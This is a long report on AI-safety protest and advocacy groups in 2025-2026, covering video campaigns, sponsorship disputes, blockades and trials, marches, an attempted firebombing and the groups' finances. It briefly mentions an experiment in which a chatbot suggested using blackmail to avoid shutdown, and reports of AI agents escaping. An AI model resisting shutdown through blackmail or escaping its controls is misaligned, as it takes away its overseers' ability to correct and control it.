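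Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly at Mox and a local social event, which AI safety creators they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch therefore gave Miles's audience the study's largest weight, 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations. This makes sense for a donor who wants more safety researchers, but ControlAI has a different aim. A campaign that needs voters in a particular constituency would weight the audiences differently, and might prefer a presenter unknown to the people Abramovitch asked.

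### From watching to acting

Suppose a viewer sees a video about superintelligence and wants to do something. She has to notice the link, open the page, enter her details and send a message to her representative, and a campaign can lose her at any of these steps. Few creators publish enough figures to show where people drop out. The available rates measure different actions:

| Video | Views | Action | Number | Per 100 views |
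|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siliconversations, on emailing representatives | about 80,000 | Emails sent | over 2,000 | 2.5 |
| AI in Context, first video | 8.9 million | New subscribers | about 197,000 | 2.2 |
| Trazzi's most-viewed TikTok | 1.4 million | New followers | 11,000 | 0.8 |

A video by Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, used ControlAI's emailing tool. Trazzi, who reported the video's figures after talking to ControlAI's staff, said it produced many more emails than ControlAI's video with Rational Animations, which drew far more views. He thought it worked because the whole video was about sending an email, whereas other creators usually discuss AI in general and leave a link in the description.

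The 2.5 percent figure counts emails per view, and one person can send several emails. Across ControlAI's British and American campaigns, about 30,000 people had sent 160,000 messages by January 2026, a little over five each. If Siliconversations' viewers did the same, about 400 of them took part, or one for every 200 views. That is still a good response for a free video, but a campaign should not expect 2.5 percent of viewers to become active supporters. The emails also change little if they work like those sent by ControlAI's British subscribers, which led directly to perhaps one lawmaker's signature for every one or two thousand emails.

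Subscribers are easier to gain but have done less. At the end of 2025, the AI in Context team said it had not decided how to measure its impact or what it wanted viewers to do next. The impact might take years to measure. Abramovitch thinks people often need one to three years of exposure before they make a big career change. A campaign could learn something sooner by giving each video its own link and counting how many visitors complete each step.

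### Who paid, and who decides what to say

The SciShow episode started the sharpest argument about sponsorship. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a post on fromjason.xyz, objects that ControlAI paid for the entire episode, though it does not accuse Green of hiding the money. Viewers of a sponsored tablet review can usually tell the presenter's opinion from the advertisement in the middle, but the post argues that this whole video was an advertisement.

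He also noticed that Green read out the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". The video's description didn't include the word either, but it linked to a ControlAI page that used it three times. Viewers who clicked the link saw a more frightening claim than the one Green had made.

Green told the Post that he wanted his audience to hear a variety of views. He mentioned unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Sanders, Soares and critics of AI companies' hype. He wrote that his own inclination was that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he called himself a very optimistic person. This may explain the missing word, and it suggests that ControlAI did not buy his opinion. But a viewer who trusted Green could easily have thought he shared his sponsor's main fear.

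fromjason.xyz goes too far in other places. The blogger claims that several Nobel laureates signed a different document, not the 2023 statement, but Hinton and Hassabis signed the statement and both have since won Nobel Prizes. He also agrees with Carl Brown, a YouTuber whom ControlAI had approached, that it seems to act as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". That is a strange description of a group that wants to outlaw what the leading companies are trying to build. His narrower worry, that ControlAI's proposed licences would hurt open models and help large firms, is more plausible.

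David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI say that safety campaigners want rules that would favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's philanthropy declined to comment and Tallinn did not reply. Kokotajlo denied that campaigners were raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw a real risk that many people in AI safety were too close to them.

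Funders can also influence a video's subject without editing its script. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required its dozen or so fellows to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. Fellows could cover job losses instead of extinction, for example, and draw their own conclusions.

Even creators without sponsors have reasons to exaggerate. Spartz said his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video became his 10-million-view hit. People who saw only the title could have mistaken a laboratory test for a real crime.

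Groups on the other side of the debate have been more secretive. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote largely pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers", and that most of their posts did not disclose the payment. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation of Build American AI, a group backed by technology investors. The group reportedly gave creators suggested scripts, and some posts had an advertising label that did not make clear who was paying.

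SciShow's viewers could find out that ControlAI had paid, but they also needed to know whether ControlAI had approved the script and whether Green believed what he was reading. A creator could answer both questions in one sentence at the start of a video. Grant-funded channels, whose viewers see no sponsor's message, could do the same.

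## Marches, walkouts and civil disobedience by newer groups

PauseAI forbids blocking a company's front door, which can leave protesters with a criminal record. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been active in PauseAI, wanted to use this tactic and founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she had "kicked them out" because they were pushing for illegal protest.

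### Stop AI and the locked door

Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on both AGI and superintelligence, whereas PauseAI would let development resume if it became safe. In October 2024 Stop AI announced a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office. Its members planned to return after each arrest until a court kept them in custody, and then to use a necessity defense at trial.

The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm, as when a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The organisers hoped that winning would leave them free to block AI offices as often as they liked, and they also wanted the publicity. According to Morgan, Stop AI said its trial would be the first in which "a jury of normal people" was asked about the extinction threat from AI.

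The blockade that led to a jury trial took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

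Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her defence wanted Sam Altman as a witness, and in November 2025 a member of the team walked on stage during his public talk with the basketball coach Steve Kerr and handed him a subpoena. The court quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell did testify. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (2026) says he described how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe.

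The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. Kaufmyn's lawyer said the judge then dismissed the first count on free-speech grounds. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, required her to serve seven of them, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026).

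Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August and seems to have been the first person to serve a sentence over AI risk. Supporters called her the first to go to jail over it, but Reichstadter had spent time in the county jail the previous December, accused of breaking a court order to keep away from OpenAI.

David Krueger, the AI researcher who founded Evitable, says in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence. Russell's testimony could support only part of that defence. California also requires that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, and the police had offered Kaufmyn one a few feet away. Jurors could have believed everything Russell said and still doubted that padlocking one office on a Saturday did anything to prevent the disaster. An acquittal would not have bound later juries, so the hope that protesters could block doors without being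 convicted was probably never realistic.

Kaufmyn's jailing attracted more attention than her trial. About 20 supporters held a press conference on the morning of her first court date, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Her week in jail made news in Britain and India. Before she went to jail, Stop AI had started demonstrating outside City Hall, because Kaufmyn thinks it is up to legislators to stop the companies. She hopes to win over the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew when she taught at the City College. He could be a respectable ally for Stop AI, though San Francisco cannot pass an international ban.

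### Two hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence and call for an end to AI development. Days later Michaël Trazzi, the filmmaker who also posts AI clips on TikTok, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

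Neither company responded. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, and told Gazetteer SF that he stopped when his "body was beginning to shut down". In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks outside the office of Miami-Dade's mayor in a protest over climate change.

Morgan reports that Reichstadter had left Stop AI in August amid internal disputes, and the group later said it had removed him. Some coverage nonetheless treats his strike as a Stop AI action. Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with the group in 2026, when he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, so the break may not have been complete.

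A hunger strike puts pressure on its target only if the public is watching and holds the target responsible for what happens to the striker. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the two strikes. That was good publicity for a protest by two men, but evidently not enough to make either company think it had to respond.

### Kirchner's disappearance and the attack on Altman's home

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, and began to talk about more than extinction. Hall had noticed that when people get too scared "they just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently thought the group was abandoning its radical message, and he stormed out of a planning meeting in November. Goldman reports that Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall during the dispute and suggested giving up nonviolence.

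Kirchner then disappeared. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that he had threatened to go to its San Francisco offices and "murder people". The evidence for the threat is what those callers said. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and at the press conference for her trial Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Altman's house. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building, according to Goldman.

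He had traceable links to two groups. About two years earlier he had joined PauseAI's public Discord server, where he posted 34 messages by PauseAI's count. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. Elmore pointed out that PauseAI US organises its volunteers through separate channels, and said he had never had an official role.

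The suspect had also introduced himself on Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that someone firmly told him yes and that he stopped posting several months before the attack. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI added that it had removed both its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence.

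Most of these details come from the groups themselves, which had strong reason to keep their distance from him. Still, none of the details suggest that anyone in either group knew about the attack or encouraged it. He was connected to PauseAI but was not a member, whereas Kirchner had co-founded Stop AI.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that people who keep announcing imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers without asking them to do anything. She does not claim that the groups called for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He says the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the nineteenth century, turned to violence because nobody had listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders,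 said the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

The exchange on Stop AI's forum could support either side. A clear rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but the man who asked about it is now accused of attacking a house. One case cannot show whether the groups more often calm frightened people or frighten them further.

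Weiss-Blatt identifies a real difficulty with the rhetoric. Krueger told the crowd before Kaufmyn's trial that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", and urged people to respond with nonviolent action. Most people believe they may use force against someone holding a gun to their head. So a campaigner who talks this way also has to explain why violence would be wrong or would fail, which a forum rule does not do.

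Other attacks in 2026 seem unrelated to fears of human extinction. Formosa Deportiva mentions gunshots fired into an Indianapolis politician's home over data centre plans, and smashed windows at an AI institute in Montreal. Lubrano expects more violence of this kind if governments ignore demands for accountability.

### Stop the AI Race: a promise with a condition

Trazzi went on to lead Stop the AI Race. Its single demand is that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly promise a conditional pause.

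Executives often say that if their company stopped alone, a less careful rival would take the lead. The conditional promise is meant to answer this objection. If Amodei made it, Anthropic would not have to stop until OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese labs were ready to do the same. Trazzi told marchers in July that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop".

The condition also makes the promise easy to give and hard to enforce. If one lab refuses, all the others are released from their promises, and the demand does not specify what would make a pause credible. A chief executive could sign the promise, confident of never having to keep it. Public promises of this kind might still be useful, because they would show which company was preventing a pause.

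No lab had responded directly by July, according to Financial Express (2026). The group's website cites a January interview in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked about a collective pause, said "I think so", though this was not a commitment to pause.

In March 2026 nearly 200 people, by Trazzi's own count, marched from Anthropic's San Francisco office to OpenAI's and xAI's. He called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. On 11 July about 400 marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *San Francisco*, an article on the German left-wing site rf-news, puts the crowd at about 350 and lists PauseAI, Evitable, Stop AI and a group called QuitGPT among the organisers. Attendance had roughly doubled in under four months, though a broader coalition recruited for the July march.

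Police closed streets for the July march, and rf-news mentions no arrests. Trazzi led the crowd in obscene chants about Altman and Amodei. Some marchers went beyond the official demand and called for restrictions on all new training.

### Pull the Plug and the London march

Harry Atkinson, the former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, the co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, want citizens' assemblies to decide how companies may develop AI. In such an assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. Pull the Plug wants these recommendations to be legally binding. Transformer notes that climate campaigners have asked for assemblies for years, usually with little success.

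An assembly might decide that AI development should continue. A campaigner who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could hardly accept that result, so PauseAI and Pull the Plug want different things even when they march together. An advantage of demanding an assembly is that people can support it without having made up their minds about extinction, because the demand is only that the public should choose.

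The two groups held their joint march on 28 February 2026, with support from the youth group Mad Youth Organise. Marchers walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, then sat down in small groups to discuss their fears. Transformer reported an estimated 300 people at the peak, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the day. *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a media volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK and published by the group, describes "thousands", which is probably wrong, since even the organisers claimed far fewer.

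PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, but the other speakers had different concerns. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children. One attendee liked the speech by PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, but found the general mood a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that they did not want to support (*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*).

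By autumn Pull the Plug had about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40, and had begun disrupting events. At an AI conference in London, one member climbed onto a chair and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were at best incompetent. A clip of the protest got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post picked it up. In October four members went to a hotel where an Nvidia executive was addressing an industry dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted until they were wrestled out, while a third, a bartender named Emma, filmed them for Instagram.

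### Irreplaceable's walkout

Irreplaceable tried to turn out people in many places at once. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded it, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). This is compatible with the earlier report that it originated from the Center for AI Safety, since the Center could have started the project and recruited them to lead it.

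Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for its walkout on 20 October 2026. Evitable and Stop the AI Race were among them, but most were progressive groups that mainly work on other causes, such as the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch. They demanded a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it.

The campaign page cites the nuclear freeze movement as its model. In June 1982 a million people filled Central Park in New York, and, according to Irreplaceable, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The two governments did eventually agree to abolish a whole class of their missiles, but that treaty came more than five years later, under a new Soviet leader. The rally was also on a Saturday, so it did not require a walkout.

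KQED reports rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. France 24 counted more than 50 cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. Neither gives a national attendance figure, and the number of places is a very poor guide to the number of protesters. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn as few, the total would be around 1,200, though some cities surely drew more.

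Local organisers adapted the demand. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* describes a rally outside Colorado's utilities commission, where the organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. Colorado could adopt these measures without waiting for Congress, but a ban on local data centres would mostly move them to another state.

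Three weeks later the campaign went to court. In a complaint dated 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking a Californian law against unfair business practices (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, describes their aim as a freeze on frontier AI development. The non-profits cite as evidence the July escape of OpenAI's agents and the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

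Stop AI had also wanted to use an AI executive's words in a San Francisco court, but to excuse its own lawbreaking. Irreplaceable accuses the companies of breaking the law, which is a more comfortable position for a campaign. The case is still not easy to win, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves. The judge may therefore never consider whether AI endangers humanity.

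### Who came, and why

| Protest | Day | Attendance | Concerns that reporters recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| London march | Saturday, 28 February 2026 | about 300 at peak (Transformer) | Creative work, environment, corporate power, extinction |
| San Francisco march | March 2026 | nearly 200 (Trazzi) | Not recorded |
| San Francisco march | Saturday, 11 July 2026 | about 400 (Financial Express) | Job cuts, rents, environment, extinction |
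| Walkout, OpenAI's office | Tuesday, 20 October 2026 | about two dozen (KQED) | Data centres' water use, power of technology companies |

Protesters in London talked to Transformer's reporter about data centres and water more than almost anything else. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were using their work to replace them, and one had spent six hours making a flag describing AI as "the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was prominent in the news that week, but the protesters the reporter asked about it had not been following it, which suggests that the march attracted people from well outside the AI world.

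AI workers and students joined the July march in San Francisco, and many marchers talked about layoffs. In October the students' organiser at the Colorado School of Mines, who studies environmental engineering, said that classmates were cheating with AI and that people who had spent four years learning to program were graduating into a job market with little demand for them. Speakers at the Boston walkout planned to cover jobs, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

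The people who have given up the most for the cause tend to be those who fear extinction. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could kill everyone within two years. She says she cries about it a few times a week. Emma had never taken direct action before the hotel dinner. She joined Pull the Plug because a summer of news about escaped agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made her afraid of a catastrophe.

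Irreplaceable's walkout drew the smallest crowd in the table, even though it had the longest list of grievances, which should have made it easier to attract people. It was held on a Tuesday, which is hard for people with jobs, and the group was two months old and spread its supporters over dozens of places. The July march had one demand and was held in one location on a Saturday. These practical differences probably explain more of the gap in turnout than the message does.

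### The argument over disruption

Stop AI claims on its website that nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate. Emma made a more modest argument to Formosa Deportiva, saying that people who read about AI doom easily conclude that it is too late, and that interrupting an executive shows them they can do something. Disruption also helps small groups get press coverage, since there would have been little to report if four people had lawfully held a banner on the pavement outside the hotel.

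Fournes thinks direct action is "extremely counterproductive". He expects society to react with something like "an immune response", and says lawbreaking gives AI companies "a golden opportunity" to call the campaigners criminals and turn the public against the whole movement. Several Pull the Plug activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and one had glued herself to roads in climate protests, a tactic that angered many of the people it was meant to persuade.

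His warning applies more to blocking roads than to blocking offices. A driver who misses a hospital appointment has reason to resent the protesters, but few members of the public minded when OpenAI's staff could not use their front door. Shouting at a dinner harms even fewer people. But a group cannot count on the public to distinguish between these actions, or on its members to stop at the mildest. San Francisco's district attorney presented Kaufmyn's conviction as a rejection of protesters who "endanger public safety", although her office's account of the blockade mentions no injuries.

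Obeying the law did not fully protect PauseAI either. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's house was attacked, and when she landed, reporters were asking her about the suspect. Fournes had marched through London with Pull the Plug in February, telling the crowd that they did not agree on everything. He could defend that as cooperation on a lawful march, but newspaper readers who see both groups' names on the same banner may not know which one interrupts dinners.

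## Money and staff

The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. PauseAI Global has operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, which is about what the institute spent every five days in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's figures come from its independently audited *Financial Statements*. Most of the other figures come from the groups' own leaders, often in posts asking for money. Da Rui and Fournes gave PauseAI Global's total in such a post in mid-2026. The first financial year of PauseAI's Dutch foundation ran from February 2024 to December 2025, and PauseAI promised an annual report within six months of the year's end.

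In the table, a dash means that the accounts and posts behind it give no figure, not that the group refuses to publish one.

| Group | Annual income or spending | Paid staff | Largest known funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | About $200,000 a year on average (2023 to mid-2026) | An executive team and several country organisers (mid-2026) | — |
| PauseAI US | — | 3 (mid-2026) | Future of Life Institute, $200,000 (May 2026) |
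| PauseAI UK | Costs of about £100,000 (June 2026) | Number not given; led by a director and a deputy | PauseAI Global, until June 2026 |
| ControlAI | About ten times PauseAI's budget, by Fournes's estimate (mid-2026) | About 5 brief lawmakers in Britain, Canada and Germany (early 2026); total — | — |
| MIRI | Spending of about $7.1 million (2025) | About 7 in communications (December 2025); total — | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $1.6 million (2025) |
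| Future of Life Institute | Income $45.4 million, spending $46.2 million (2025) | Number not given; payroll $5.0 million (2025) | Lightcone Foundation, $45.2 million (2025) |
| Stop AI, Pull the Plug, Irreplaceable | — | — | — |

Adding up the column would count some money twice, because the institute gave $26.7 million of its spending to other charities. Its own work cost about $19.5 million, including $5.8 million for marketing and communications. Fournes put its total spending in 2024 at $17 million, which would mean spending nearly tripled in a year.

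His estimate for ControlAI, where he does not work, is much rougher. In a comment explaining why ControlAI reaches more people than PauseAI, he wrote that its budget was "an order of magnitude above ours". That would be about $2 million a year if he was thinking of PauseAI's average since 2023.

MIRI's shift to public outreach has not noticeably raised its spending. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. The peak was in 2020, when it had its largest staff and still put research first. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026.

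### Two technology fortunes

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent them to him without his asking. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million in its tax filing.

Buterin's name does not appear in the 2025 accounts. One donor provided 99 percent of that year's income, and the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit, gave $45.2 million. Lightcone may well hold part of what Buterin gave, but only its own records could confirm that.

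The institute's executive director also sits on Lightcone's board. The institute did no fundraising in 2025 and ended the year with $2.9 million in cash, enough for about three weeks. It would soon run short of money if Lightcone stopped paying, though the shared leadership makes it unlikely that Lightcone would stop suddenly. This arrangement also means the institute doesn't have to persuade many independent donors that its campaigns work.

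Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the institute, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant, and Tallinn and a few other funders use those estimates to divide the money. In 2025 the fund offered MIRI $1.6 million if other donors matched it.

MIRI met the condition but missed its overall target. It was in no immediate financial danger, since it had expected to start 2026 with $10 million even without donations. It wanted $16 million, enough for two years' spending, so that it could hire people and start long projects without worrying about the next fundraiser.

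One reader of the appeal asked MIRI to list its recent projects with their costs and results. An employee replied that MIRI suits donors who will pay for varied experiments, many of which fail, in the hope of an occasional big success. He counted the book as a success and the research push of 2020 and 2021 as a good bet that produced essentially nothing. A donor comparing MIRI with PauseAI would still need to know what the book campaign cost.

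### Small donors and AI company employees

The smaller groups also depend on a few donors. Manifund's *PauseAI US* page lists donations from around late 2024, including $400, $850, $5,000 and $90,000. PauseAI US withdrew $100,000 in that period, so the $90,000 donor supplied most of it.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the money comes from people who work in AI. Some donors expect a lot of money from them soon. A would-be donor who commented on da Rui and Fournes's post was looking for causes that would not "shortly be inundated with Anthropic money". The commenter thought PauseAI US might qualify because Holly Elmore condemns working for Anthropic.

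The same donor had put most of the money in a donor-advised fund, which lets Americans claim a tax deduction first and choose charities later. PauseAI US was the easier choice because it is an American charity, while PauseAI Global is Dutch. PauseAI US also received a $200,000 grant in May 2026 to raise public awareness and build community engagement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026).

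PauseAI's appeals to ordinary supporters are modest. For 2026 it tried to raise €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month each for a year. Each stipend would cover expenses and perhaps a few lost hours of paid work. The French chapter is closest to supporting itself, with more than 100 paying members and its own payroll. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who attended the first PauseCon, initiated and funded the second.

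### What PauseAI would do with more

In an undated funding plan, PauseAI reported having about €90,000 in the bank and spending little, because almost everyone was a volunteer. It has since hired an executive team. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes had money only until October.

There are three proposed budgets for PauseAI Global. With $300,000 a year, it could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. About $1 million would pay for more organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". About $3.5 million would add public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the European Union, a content team and PauseAI's first paid campaigns.

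Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement within two years. Donors have reason to discount his estimate because he is asking for the money. PauseAI's record so far shows what a small, highly motivated group can do with little money, and the next few hundred thousand dollars might achieve less per dollar than the first.

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, supported funding PauseAI but suggested that it might have a reputation problem. The commenter argued that many people agree with a pause, yet the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence attracted far more support than PauseAI's similar one. Fournes replied that PauseAI reaches fewer people because it has less money. He also acknowledged that people such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect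 a position in the middle. More money could help PauseAI reach more people, but it would do little to bring in scientists who are deliberately avoiding a protest group.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work and could pay for PauseAI's most ambitious budget many times over. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

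Coefficient's past grants are limited evidence of what it thinks of public campaigns. In 2020 it recommended $7.7 million for MIRI, which was then doing research. It recommended more than $9 million for the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023, a period that includes the extinction statement, but the Center also does technical research and trains researchers. Neither case shows whether Coefficient would pay for marches, lobbying for a ban or sponsored videos. A grant to one of the protest groups, or a published reason for refusing one, would be much better evidence.

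### PauseAI UK runs short

Small groups can get into financial difficulty quickly, as PauseAI UK did once PauseAI Global stopped covering its costs. Miller (2026) published an appeal for funds in *One Year of PauseAI UK* on 5 June, when the chapter had funding only until the end of that month.

A reader asked Miller whether he really had a month to find £25,000, a quarter of the annual budget. He answered that the chapter needed to raise about £100,000 a year from the end of June. It had raised about £5,000 since the post went up.

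Later, in an undated appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK reported raising about £13,000 from individuals in two months. It had enough money for around three months at minimum spending. At its normal rate of spending, £13,000 would last less than seven weeks, so the group was either spending less or had other money. It was still operating that autumn, when it held its march.

The shortage came when Miller wanted to hold another conference and a protest at least twice as large as the February march. He had also just started a campaign for a law on AI companies' liability, and was working on a PhD. His deputy, Matilda da Rui, was helping to raise money for PauseAI Global, which itself had only a few months' funding and could not promise to rescue the chapter. Donors who waited to see whether the chapter survived would have reduced its chances.

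### The money in American elections

Election groups have much more money. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It raised $20 million of that in ten days, which is slightly more than the Future of Life Institute spent on its own work in 2025 and more than 60 times PauseAI Global's annual survival budget.

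Public First Action's organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs that oppose candidates who want AI regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. The best-known one on the industry's side, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

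MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI Global and PauseAI UK together spend about $54 million a year, including the grants that the institute passes on. Leading the Future alone raised more than twice as much in a year. Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, has also raised more than those four groups spend. Its supporters have put their money into elections, while the protest groups still struggle to pay a few organisers.

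These totals come from the political groups' own announcements, and can include promised donations and money held by affiliated non-profits, which can often keep their donors secret. Super PACs must report their donations and spending to the Federal Election Commission, so their filings would show how much each had received and spent.

### Are the protests manufactured?

Some opponents think that rich donors have created the alarm about AI. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, put "protests" in quotation marks after demonstrators marched on OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. David Sacks expressed a similar suspicion with the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". The claim that a few wealthy people fund the campaigns needs separate evidence from the claim that hardly anyone would protest without their money.

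The Future of Life Institute, the biggest organisation, depends almost entirely on one foundation. PauseAI US had three employees and what its development director called a "shoestring budget", so the institute's $200,000 grant was probably important to it.

The second claim fits PauseAI badly. The federation says about 200 people a month apply to volunteer. A software developer commented on da Rui and Fournes's post that he had left his job after PauseCon Brussels and had volunteered full-time since March. Fournes himself worked unpaid for two years. These accounts come from people who want PauseAI to succeed, but a network directed by wealthy patrons would hardly need a public appeal to give ten volunteers €175 a month. T-shirts and props are also poor evidence of a rich sponsor, since a few hundred shirts cost a few thousand dollars.

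Donors pay for organisers, training and travel, and more people probably march as a result. Trade unions and churches also employ organisers, and their members' opinions are still their own. If wealthy donors are manufacturing concern about AI, they are probably doing so more through advertisements than through marches. The institute's marketing budget for 2025 was nearly ten times what PauseAI Global had spent in three years.

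Fournes, one of PauseAI's leaders, says that surveys already show many people are worried but that PauseAI lacks the money to organise them. Da Rui, another leader, in turn accuses opponents of trying to fake grassroots support for the industry. PauseAI UK offers a small test of whether people join its marches mainly because of a donor's money. Its main funder was due to stop paying at the end of June, but the group still marched in the autumn, which is hard to explain if the money was the main reason people came. The march isn't evidence about Stop the AI Race or Irreplaceable, whose accounts would be the place to look.

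## How the groups expect public pressure to work

Campaigners brief peers, padlock doors and sponsor science videos, mostly in the hope that public concern will lead to a law or a treaty. The table shows how each group expects its actions to lead to the outcome it wants.

| Group | Main activity | Audience | Change it expects | Who decides | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Local groups, lawful protest, letters to representatives | Voters | Politicians see an organised bloc that cares | National governments | A treaty pausing the most powerful general AI |
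| ControlAI | Briefings and draft bills, backed by paid videos | Lawmakers, then the public | Lawmakers understand the danger and say so publicly | Parliaments, then a coalition of states | National and international bans on superintelligence |
| MIRI | A book, essays, interviews | Policymakers, their advisers, the public | They accept that superintelligence would kill everyone | The major powers | A worldwide halt |
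| Future of Life Institute | Open letters, coalitions, advertising | Public figures and their followers | Concern becomes respectable across parties | Congress and other governments | A ban until scientists and the public agree to lift it |
| Stop AI | Blockades and the trials that follow | The public, through juries and the press | People see AI development as an emergency | Legislators | A permanent international ban |
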